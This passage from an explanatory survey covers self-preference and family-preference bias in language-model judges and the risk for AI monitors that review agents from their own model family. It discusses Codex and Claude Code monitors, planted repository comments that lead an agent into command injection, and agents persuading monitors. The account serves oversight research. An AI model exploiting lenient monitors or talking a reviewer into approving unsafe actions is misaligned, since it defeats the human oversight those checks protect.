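# Self-preference bias and the independence of AI monitors that judge their own model family

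## Judges, monitors and model families

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model to favour its own work when it grades writing. Researchers first noticed it in benchmarks, where developers had begun to use one model to score the answers of others because there was too much text for people to grade. Software companies now use the same arrangement to supervise AI systems. They let a language model write code, send email and run commands, and assign a second model to check what it does. The second model often comes from the same company and shares much of the first one's training, which raises the question of how independent the check can be.

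### Scoring texts and checking actions

A judge is a language model that a researcher or developer asks to assess an output. In pairwise judging, the model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it reads a single answer and gives it a mark. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used both forms on summaries of news articles. For pairs, they took the probability the model assigned to each option, so every verdict came with a degree of confidence. For single summaries, they asked for a mark from one to five and averaged the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, so a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a four and 0.4 to a five gives the summary 4.4.

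An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a code editor or an email account, over several steps. A monitor is a judge that reviews an agent's actions to flag, block or approve them. According to OpenAI's documentation, its coding agent, Codex, works inside a restricted area of the computer and files a request when it needs to act outside that area. A separate reviewer agent decides whether the action should run and gives a reason. If the reviewer refuses, the coding agent must find a safer route or stop and ask the user.

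A judge's mistake on a benchmark distorts a ranking, whereas a monitor's mistake may let a deletion go ahead. A monitor also usually assesses one proposed action at a time, which is closer to pointwise than to pairwise judging, so a bias measured by showing a judge two texts may not be equally strong in a monitor.

### Families, lineages and the reasons for using relatives

A model family is a set of models that one developer releases as a single line and that usually share an architecture, data and training methods. Examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, each of which comes in several sizes. The boundaries between families are partly conventional. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) treats Gemma as its own family, while *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) groups it with Gemini, Google's commercial line.

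Lineage is a broader term for the chain of base models and training data from which a model descends, which can include work by more than one developer. A start-up might take Llama's published weights and train them further on answers from a GPT model. The product would have its own brand name, Meta's architecture and some of the tendencies of OpenAI's model, and a buyer who went by the name alone would assume it was unrelated to either company's models.

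Developers have practical reasons for choosing a monitor from the agent's own model family. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already read (the KV cache), and a monitor that continues the agent's own conversation can reuse them. Khullar and colleagues name the saved computation as one attraction of that design. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, which presented the Codex reviewer, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explained that they ran it on GPT-5.4 Thinking because more powerful models were better in their tests at recognising risk and working out what the user had wanted. The most powerful model available to a leading developer is usually its own, and the developer has full access to that model, both before release and for further training. Confidentiality is probably another reason, since an agent's transcript may contain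 unreleased code and passwords that a company would rather not send to a competitor's servers.

### From patch to verdict

A coding agent might receive a report that downloads fail when a file name contains a space. It reads the relevant files and finds a comment, apparently from a maintainer, that recommends passing the file name straight to the system's command line. Khullar and colleagues planted comments like this in code repositories and kept the cases in which a model followed them. If the agent follows the comment, its patch fixes the bug but lets anyone who can choose a file name run commands on the server. The agent submits the patch as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code. A second model of the same family then receives the patch, perhaps with the bug report and the rest of the repository, checks it for faults, and returns either a risk score or a decision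 to approve, block or escalate.

Partiality could enter at several points along this path. The patch follows the family's habits of naming, commenting and layout, so it resembles code the reviewer would have written. The developer may ask for a rating within the agent's own conversation instead of a new one, so that the patch appears as the reviewer's own earlier work. The reviewer may also see the agent's explanation of why the change is safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor from which the company withholds the agent's prose, because the agent could otherwise talk the monitor into a bad decision. Even an impartial reviewer may know as little about command-line injection as the agent did.

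OpenAI uses a code reviewer that is the same underlying model as the Codex code writer, with a different task. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They tested the reviewer on known bugs from OpenAI's codebase. It found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when they gave it less computation. In deployment, 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human pull requests.

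Those figures do not establish that the reviewer is lenient towards a model from its own family. Codex may leave behind bugs that are harder for any reviewer to find, and the OpenAI team itself suggests a difference in difficulty. The test also counts only bugs that people had already confirmed. The team concludes that the reviewer has stayed about as effective on Codex's code as on human code.

### Three kinds of favouritism, and shared blind spots

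A lenient verdict on the patch may have any of four causes, which are easy to confuse because they all lead to the same approval.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over others. Panickssery and colleagues add the condition that human annotators consider the texts equal in quality, because a strong model that picks its own answer may be right. Later researchers call self-preference harmful when a judge picks its own answer even though the alternative is objectively better. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in a purely empirical sense, without claiming that models are self-aware, and on their definition a model can prefer its own text without being able to recognise it.

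Family preference is the extra support a judge gives a candidate because both belong to the same model family. To isolate it, Awuni and colleagues made sure that no judge evaluated its own output. For example, a large Qwen model might compare an answer from a smaller Qwen model with one from a Llama model. In all four families, answers did a few percentage points better with judges from their own family than with judges from other families.

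Self-attribution bias, a term from Khullar and colleagues, means rating an action as safer or more correct because the conversation presents it as the rater's own. The rater judges a single text instead of choosing between two. The experimenters show the model the same patch, word for word, either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier turn. If the rating is higher in the second case, the patch's style or quality cannot be the reason. The patch's position in the conversation affected the rating much more than telling the model outright that it wrote the patch, which made little difference.

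Two models with similar training may share blind spots, even if neither favours the other. They then fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict from their separate error rates, which statisticians call correlated errors. Suppose an agent writes a dangerous patch in 10% of its tasks and a reviewer misses 10% of dangerous patches in general. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 1% of tasks end with a dangerous patch in the main code. If the reviewer misses exactly the faults the agent tends to make, the figure rises to 10%, the same as with no reviewer.

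*Chain-of-Models* (2026) gave judges questions with misleading cues, such as a claim that most people favour a certain answer, and then had a second model audit the judgment. An auditor from the judge's own family recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to the cues. This is consistent with models in the same family sharing blind spots. However, no model tested resisted every cue, so choosing an auditor from a different family does not by itself ensure a reliable audit.

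If a reviewer misses a fault in an agent's code, a developer can test whether the cause is favouritism or a shared blind spot by placing the same fault in a human programmer's code. The reviewer will catch it there if it was favouring the agent, but miss it again if it shares the agent's blind spot. Hiding who wrote the code might remove favouritism, but it would not help with a blind spot.

### Order bias and order swapping

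Judges also have biases unrelated to authorship. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites findings that pointwise judges give lower scores to text in languages with little training data. In pairwise experiments, the most troublesome bias is order bias (also called position bias), the tendency to pick whichever answer comes first or last. If an experimenter always placed the judge's own text first, they could mistake a bias toward the first answer for self-preference.

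The standard remedy is order swapping, in which the experimenter shows the judge every pair twice, once in each order, and combines the verdicts. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the two confidence scores, so a judge whose confidence in its own summary is 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second has an overall preference of 0.6. Swapping also shows how unstable the verdicts are. In their experiments, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

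Newer judges vary just as widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdict rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The direction of the bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts 908 order-dependent verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5, of which 794 favored the second text in both orders and one favored the first, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such verdicts and a much weaker lean. Scoring against a rubric does not remove order bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), even the judge with the least order bias ranked a different answer first for 21 to 38% of prompts once the experimenters balanced the order.

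Not every reversal shows order bias, since a judge may waver on a close call. Awuni and colleagues give a simple way to limit how many reversals wavering can explain. If a judge has a stable preference between two texts and picks the preferred one with probability *p* each time, swapping the order changes the winner with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. If the judge instead ignores content and picks the first text with probability *q*, the winner changes whenever it picks the same position both times. This happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never less than one half. Across their four judges, 55.4% of pairs reversed. For Gemma the figure was 78.8%, which corresponds to a judge that ignores content and picks the first text about 88% of the time.

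When a judge's verdict reverses after the order of the answers is swapped, Awuni and colleagues count the pair as a tie. This cancels out position bias, but also any real preference the judge had on that pair. A strongly order-biased judge can therefore look fairer to other families than it is.

### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

Two error rates matter for a monitor that approves or blocks actions. The miss rate (false-negative rate) is the share of bad actions it fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate (false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions it flags. Recall, another common measure, is one minus the miss rate.

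A developer can usually lower a monitor's false-alarm rate by accepting a higher miss rate, or the reverse. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code, first applies a quick filter with instructions to err on the side of blocking, then reconsiders whatever the filter caught. On 10,000 ordinary actions, the second step cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the second step raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. That 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

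Because most actions are harmless, even a small false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. If 50 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a monitor with these two rates would stop about 41 of them and about 40 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be about half. Programmers tend to ignore a reviewer that often raises false alarms, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in their code reviewer to get fewer of them.

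A miss rate also depends on the test cases. The same Anthropic monitor missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. In a later experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it missed 11% of a set of dangerous commands, while paid human testers approved 86% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so careful engineers might do better.

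Both error rates depend on the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. When Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate patches for correctness, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation and 0.89 in the same response in which the model wrote the patch. The ratings put about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order in the first case and about one in nine in the second.

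AUROC can miss a monitor's bias toward its own model family because it measures how the monitor ranks patches, not which ones pass a fixed threshold. Suppose a monitor rates three faulty patches 2, 3 and 4 and three sound ones 6, 7 and 8, and the developer rejects everything below 5. Every verdict is correct. If the monitor adds two points to each patch because a model from its own family wrote it, the sound patches still outscore the faulty ones and the AUROC stays at 1.0, but two of the three faulty patches pass. If it instead adds three points to only the faulty patches, the AUROC falls to 0.78 and all three pass. A developer who set the threshold using patches by other authors would not anticipate either change.

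## Measuring whether a judge favours its own answers

A strong model that compares its summaries with those of a much weaker model may pick its own nine times out of ten, but a careful human reader might pick them just as often. To tell favouritism from better writing, an experimenter needs evidence of the answers' quality that does not come from the judge.

### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

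Self-preference is harmful when a judge supports its own answer even though the other answer is better, and legitimate when its own answer is the better one. A judge's support for an answer is the probability it assigns to choosing that answer, averaged over both orders of presentation.

Self-preference bias is easiest to measure when anyone can check the answers. Wei-Lin Chen's group, for example, used maths problems with known solutions, programming tasks checked by tests, and multiple-choice questions. A request for a poem or for advice has no answer key, so researchers rely on human readers or other models to decide which answer was better.

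The word "harmful" describes the result without identifying the cause. A judge may pick its own wrong answer because it favours its own answers, or because the question is too hard for it and both answers look plausible. Estimates of self-preference differ largely because researchers treat these hard questions differently.

### Splitting the bias into two parts

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express a judge's overall bias through four quantities. Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better than its rival's. SP is the judge's average support for its own answer over all comparisons. LSP (legitimate self-preference) is its average support for its own answer when that answer is better, and ILSP (illegitimate self-preference, their name for the harmful kind) is its average support when that answer is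 worse. The bias is the amount by which the judge's support for itself exceeds the share of comparisons it deserved to win:

bias = SP − Acc

SP is an average of LSP and ILSP, weighted by how often the judge's answer is better or worse, so SP = Acc · LSP + (1 − Acc) · ILSP. Substituting this and collecting the terms that contain Acc gives

bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP)

The term (1 − Acc) · ILSP is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose its own incorrect answer, and Acc · (1 − LSP) is the share in which it rejected its own correct answer.

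Suppose a judge's own answers are better in 60% of comparisons, and it gives them 0.90 support when they are better and 0.45 when they are worse. The unearned credit is 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 and the withheld credit is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, so the bias is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12. Subtracting the 0.60 support the judge deserved from its overall support for itself, 0.72, gives the same result.

The two terms can cancel. If the same judge gave its better answers only 0.70 support, the withheld credit would rise to 0.18 and the bias would be zero, even though the judge would support its own worse answers as much as before. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on ILSP.

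A high ILSP does not prove favouritism either. A judge that decides by coin toss has no preference for its own answers, but its support for them is 0.5 whether they are better or worse, so its ILSP is 0.5 and its bias is 0.5 − Acc. That bias is +0.40 if its answers deserve to win 10% of comparisons and −0.40 if they deserve to win 90%.

### The evaluator quality baseline

Roytburg and colleagues argue that real judges behave somewhat like the coin on the comparisons that determine ILSP. These comparisons use questions the judge itself answered badly, and a model that could not solve an equation may also fail to recognise the correct solution. The researchers therefore built a control, the evaluator quality baseline, which keeps the hard question but removes the judge's own answer.

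The researchers start with a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer from another model, and record the judge's support for its own answer over the reference. They then replace the judge's answer with a stand-in, an answer from a third model that was also worse than the reference, and record the judge's support again. If the judge gave its own bad answer 0.45 and the stand-in 0.40, only the difference of 0.05 counts as a sign of self-preference. When there are several stand-ins, the researchers average over them. They then use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is larger than variation between questions could easily produce.

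The matching ensures that both answers lose to the reference, but not that they are equally bad. A stand-in from a stronger model may have lost narrowly. The judge's mistakes about the problem can also distort the comparison. A judge that wrongly solves a problem as 12 will tend to favour 12 whoever wrote it, so if its own answer is 12 and the stand-in's is 14, the surplus may reflect that mistake rather than self-preference.

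Roytburg and colleagues tested both problems on their maths, code and multiple-choice data. One rerun kept only stand-ins that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The other kept only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average surplus was 12.8 percentage points with all stand-ins and 7.9 in both reruns. Smaller effects were less stable. Gemma-2-27B moved from −6.8 points with all stand-ins to +3.2 with those of similar accuracy, so a surplus of a few points in a single judge is weak evidence that it favours its own answers.

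### What disappears and what remains

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to the tasks and procedures of four earlier studies. Panickssery and colleagues had used news summaries, Wei-Lin Chen's group had used tasks with checkable answers, and Mahbub and Feng had used reading-comprehension questions. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had used everyday requests, translations and questions that invite a common falsehood. Roytburg's team ran 37,448 comparisons in total on nine datasets. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, all much less capable than the models that developers use as monitors in 2026.

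The table shows selected results. Roytburg and colleagues report the support for the judge's own answer and the difference, and the middle column is calculated by subtracting the second figure from the first.

| Judge and task | Support for its own worse answer | Support for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
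| Llama 4 Scout, reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths (MATH-500) | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths (MATH-500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The control showed that Qwen2.5-7B supported other models' wrong answers on the reading questions even more than its own, so its support for its own wrong answers was not the clear bias it had appeared to be. On everyday requests, Gemma-2-9B supported its own inferior answers about twice as much as it supported other models' inferior answers, and uncertainty about hard questions cannot explain that gap.

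The correction also changes which judges look worst. On short programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw scores of the eleven judges, 25.8%, but the highest surplus after the correction, 10.3 points. A developer who chose a code judge by raw score could have picked the one that most favoured its own answers.

Some of the remaining effects rest on little data. Strong judges make few mistakes, so there are few wrong answers to test, and the 20-point surplus for Qwen2.5-72B in maths comes from only 20 examples. On translation and truthfulness, the surplus remained significant for all six combinations of judge and task, but for these tasks the team relied on other models to decide which answers were worse.

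The news summary results may instead understate self-preference. Both OpenAI judges gave far more support to other models' worse summaries than to their own worse ones. But GPT-5.2, also an OpenAI model, decided which summaries were worse. If it favoured OpenAI models, the GPT-4 summaries it still judged worse would have been unusually poor. The stand-ins for GPT-4's summaries also came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may have been closer in quality to the winning ones.

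As further evidence for uncertainty, Roytburg and colleagues measured the entropy of the verdicts, which is highest when a judge is split evenly between two answers and zero when it is certain. Judges that were uncertain about their own wrong answers were about equally uncertain about the stand-ins, with a correlation of 0.85. This is weaker support than it seems, because entropy doesn't show which answer a judge favours. A judge that picks its own answer with probability 0.6 and the stand-in with probability 0.4 has the same entropy in both comparisons, even though it favours itself by 20 percentage points.

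### What the 89.6% figure measures

The best-known number from this work is 89.6%, but published descriptions of what it measures conflict. In the full paper's abstract, Roytburg and colleagues write that the confound they found "could reduce measurement error by 89.6%". In their introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty. The lay summary on the conference page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes the signature of true self-preference as absent in 89.6% of reported instances, which is a claim about how many findings fail. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), by other researchers, cites the figure as the share of measured self-preference that comes from uncertainty.

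The detailed results match the introduction most closely. For each combination of judge and dataset, the team calculated the percentage by which the baseline reduced the judge's ILSP. The unweighted average is 89.6% over the 50 combinations outside news summarisation, and 93.5% with the four news combinations included. So on average, a judge gave another model's worse answer about 90% as much support as it gave its own.

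Of the 54 combinations, 28 still show a statistically significant surplus for the judge's own answers. Another five show a surplus too small to distinguish from chance, and 21 show none or a negative one. About half of the earlier findings therefore still hold, though in a much reduced form.

One judge's bias against its own answers can also offset another's bias towards its own in the average. On the multiple-choice test, Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers 18.7% support and other models' wrong answers 31.3%, which counts as a 167% reduction when the average is calculated. Llama 3.3 70B counts as a 64% reduction. Capping each reduction at 100% would make the average about 85%.

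The starting point matters even more, because the 89.6% is a reduction in ILSP, and a judge that picks at random already has an ILSP of 50%. Starting from a measure of self-preference that already allowed for answer quality would make the correction smaller or reverse its direction.

### Gold judgments from outside judges

Chen, Wang and colleagues had made such an allowance. They use verdicts from models outside the contest, called gold judgments, as a stand-in for the truth. Their DBG score is the difference between the win rate the judge gives its own answers and the win rate those answers get under the gold judgments. This is the same quantity as the overall bias in the decomposition, with Acc taken from the gold judgments.

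They justify the score with a simple model of judging. Each answer has a true quality, and the judge adds a bonus *b* to its own. If δ is the true quality of the judge's answer minus that of its rival, the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). The first probability minus the second is positive only if *b* is positive.

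The DBG score still depends on the quality gap. With a bonus of 0.4 and a gap of 0.5, the judge picks its own answer with probability 0.71, compared with 0.62 for an unbiased judge, a difference of 9 percentage points. With the same bonus and a gap of 3, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.95, a difference of only 1.5 points. A judge that competes against a much weaker model can therefore get a low DBG score even though it is just as biased.

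For the gold judgments, Chen and colleagues took the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on 500 examples from each dataset. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B and gave itself 52.3% of the wins, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. The gold judgments gave Qwen 54.5%. On that evidence, Qwen had underrated its own answers and Llama had overrated its own by 4.5 points. Without the gold judgments, Qwen would have appeared to favour itself slightly.

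The method assumes that the outside judges' biases are small or cancel out. To test this, the team asked people to compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The larger model won 63% of the pairs according to the people and 66% according to the gold judgments. But the people and the gold judgments agreed on only 74% of individual pairs, and two raters with those win rates would agree on about 54% by chance. Gold judgments of this quality can support an overall win rate, because mistakes in opposite directions offset each other. They are less suited to deciding which answers a judge was wrong to prefer, which is how Roytburg and colleagues used them.

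The model also assumes that the judge assesses quality accurately apart from its bonus, but weak judges do not. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7% against Llama 3.1 70B on everyday requests, which suggests extreme self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues tested the same two models on the same dataset. The small judge gave its own worse answers 49.8% support and other models' worse answers 50.0%, so its choices were close to random. Qwen2.5-14B had a DBG score of 2.1%, but it supported its own worse answers by 9.2 points more than those of other models. The two methods rank these judges in opposite order, and for the smaller one the baseline is clearly the better guide.

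The methods agree much more closely when the judges have similar ability. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B judged each other's answers to everyday requests, their DBG scores were 6.1% and 7.6%. For the same two judges, Roytburg and colleagues started from ILSP values of about 39% and found surpluses of 5.2 and 8.6 points. The two measures average over different comparisons, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, in reducing the 39% figures, Roytburg and colleagues removed a quantity that Chen and colleagues had never counted as bias.

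Self-preference is harder to measure in models whose output probabilities are unavailable. Chen and colleagues had to count Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdict as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers, which happened in more than 45% of cases. Among the remaining verdicts, Haiku preferred its own answer 96.6% of the time, compared with 88.0% in the gold judgments. These stable verdicts probably come from the easier comparisons, in which Haiku's answer was clearly better, so even an impartial judge could produce such a gap. The team describes the result only as a possible sign of bias.

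### Pairs of equal quality

An experimenter can also compare only answers that are about equally good, which avoids having to decide which one deserved to win. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this for 20 models and 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

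Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted only firm choices, in which the model picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, they showed the model two equally good answers by others, named one of them the target in advance, and counted how often the model firmly chose the target. The bias is the first rate minus the baseline. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of cases against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 firmly chose its own answer in 19.3% of cases against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no clear bias.

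A model that picks at random would seem fair on this measure, so the team also tested whether each judge could recognise the better of two answers when the answers' marks were at least 2.5 points apart. Only 13 of the 20 judges were right at least 80% of the time. Of those 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' answers by more than 0.08, and three did neither.

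The baseline that Yang and colleagues define can remove only the effects of inconsistency, though they intend it to remove order bias and general preferences, such as one for long answers. Each of the two outside answers takes a turn as the target, so a consistent verdict always produces one success and one failure, whatever the reason for the verdict. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, that share is about 87%. If that model favoured long answers and also wrote the longest ones, it would choose its own answers far more often than the baseline, even if authorship played no part. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, handles this better. It compares how different judges rank the same answer, so any preference the judges share cancels out.

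The method also depends on what GPT-5 and Gemini consider equal. Their marks for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the gap that Yang and colleagues allow between equal answers. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, with a preference for close cases, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. Claude's apparent bias against itself may partly reflect a difference in taste. If GPT-5 and Gemini reward something in Claude's answers that Claude values less, Claude will choose the other answer.

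Some of the other answers also come from related models. The 20 include three DeepSeek models, three Llamas and two Gemmas, and one of the two markers, Gemini, comes from the same company as Gemma. If a DeepSeek judge favours other DeepSeek models as well as itself, comparing its answer with theirs will understate its self-preference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate self-preference from preference for related models. Roytburg and colleagues had the same problem with their stand-ins, but their results barely changed when they left out every model from the judge's developer.

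## Measuring whether a judge favours its own family

A developer can keep a judge from grading its own output by choosing a different model from the same family, such as a large Qwen model to check a small one. This removes the bias if judges favour only their own text. If they also favour text from other models in their family, the developer needs a judge from another family.

### Four families that judge one another

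In September 2026, Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own family, using four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). They collected one answer from each family to each of 194 open-ended prompts, drawn from three public collections. One judge from each family then compared all six pairs of answers to each prompt in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. The team dropped a fifth family, Falcon, under rules it had set in advance, because the Falcon judge declared a tie in 88.5% of its comparisons, while the other judges averaged 3.4%.

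An answer earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two presentation orders. A judge's support for a family is the mean of these scores over the family's 582 comparisons (194 prompts, each against three opponents). The results form a four-by-four grid, with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate family.

### Why rows mislead and columns do not

One way to look for favouritism is to compare a judge's support for its own family's answers with its average support for other families' answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers support of 0.620 and the others 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, a difference of −0.004. By this measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks impartial.

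But Qwen's answers may simply have been better than Yi's. The row cannot show whether they were, because it contains only one judge's opinion. Every comparison splits a single point, so the four entries in a row always add up to 2. If a judge gives its own family *P*, the other three must average (2 − *P*)/3. The row difference is therefore always 4/3 × (*P* − 0.5), which is the judge's score for its own family on a different scale.

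Awuni and colleagues therefore compare scores within each column, which keeps the candidate family fixed, to see whether its own judge supports it more than the other three judges do. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other judges gave them 0.544, a lift of 0.076. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the other judges gave them 0.421, which is also a lift of 0.076, so the two judges favour their own families equally.

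| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for other families | Row difference | Support from the other judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | +0.056 | 0.509 | +0.034 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | +0.057 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

(Llama's lift differs by 0.001 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

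A short piece of algebra shows where the row goes wrong. Write the support that judge *j* gives candidate family *c* as

P(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + γ(*j*, *c*)

Here *b*(*c*) is how far family *c* stands above or below average as rated by all four judges, and γ(*j*, *c*) is what judge *j* adds to or takes away from that. For a family *f*, the row difference is 4/3 × (*b*(*f*) + γ(*f*, *f*)) and the column difference is 4/3 × γ(*f*, *f*). The row difference therefore includes the family's strength as well as its judge's favouritism, while the column difference measures only the favouritism. For Qwen, strength contributes +0.084 and favouritism +0.076, giving a row difference of 0.160. For Yi, strength contributes −0.080, which almost cancels the +0.076 from favouritism and so hides it in the row difference.

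The lift averages 6.7 percentage points across the four families (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The individual lifts range from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and all four are statistically significant. The row method also gives an average of 6.7 points, because the strengths cancel in the overall average. It is misleading only when used to identify which family is biased.

### How firm the result is

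A lift of 6.7 points is large enough to matter in a close contest. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.09 points when the team checked in May 2026, although the leaderboard measures a somewhat different quantity. The size of the lift depends heavily on how it is calculated, and ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 variants of the analysis. It was 21.1 points on the pairs for which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, but far more of those pairs come from Qwen than from Gemma, so that figure describes a different mix of judges.

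The team also repeated part of the experiment with each family's smaller model as the judge, without the compression used earlier to save memory. The overall lift was 6.6 points. Gemma and Yi again clearly favoured their own families. Qwen's lift fell to 3.7 points and Llama's to 3.1, and on this smaller sample neither was clearly different from zero. The rerun reused the original answers. Awuni and colleagues state that no judge assessed its own output, but they do not specify which size of model wrote the answers. If the smaller models wrote them, the rerun measured self-preference as well as family preference.

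One of their checks makes the effect look more fragile than it is. The overall lift fell to 3.7 points when they left out the Qwen judge, but stayed between 7.1 and 9.1 when they left out any other. The drop mainly reflects the strength of Qwen's answers, because with three judges and four candidate families, differences in answer strength between families no longer cancel. The result is then the average row difference of the remaining judges. For Llama, Gemma and Yi, that is (0.056 + 0.057 − 0.004)/3, or 0.036, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

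A check against human opinion makes the effect look more robust than it is. Three researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The team discarded the verdicts of one researcher, who had barely agreed with the other two. The remaining two gave the same verdict on 266 pairs, a kappa of 0.482, which is only moderate agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The team then estimated the effect of shared family on a judge's support, with and without controlling for the human verdict. The coefficient was 0.370 without the control and 0.382 with it, which the team takes as a sign that quality does not explain the effect.

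The balanced design already rules out general differences in quality, so that result could hardly have come out differently. All four judges assessed every pair, so each answer, however good or bad, was assessed by one judge from its own family and three from other families. The human verdict is therefore unrelated to whether judge and candidate share a family, and adding it to the equation cannot reduce the effect much.

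The design does not show which judge was right. The Qwen judge may overrate Qwen's answers, or the other three may underrate them. A more informative analysis would use the human verdicts to select only pairs in which people preferred the other family's answer, then check whether the related judge still favoured its own family's answer more than the unrelated judges did. This would separate harmful family preference from legitimate preference.

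All four model families date from 2024, and the prompts were open-ended requests in English. The experiment did not cover code or mathematics, where tests and known solutions could have shown which judgements were right.

### A regression with human scores

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2025) used human scores from the start. They collected answers from nine models (three Claude, two GPT, two Llama and two Mistral) to 596 prompts. Three trained raters scored each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The nine models then scored the same answers one at a time, as a monitor usually does.

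The team describes the score that judge *j* gives to an answer by model *m* with a linear regression:

judge's score = α + δ(*j*) + β(*j*) × *S* + γ(*j*) × own + λ(*F*) × relative + η(*d*) + ε

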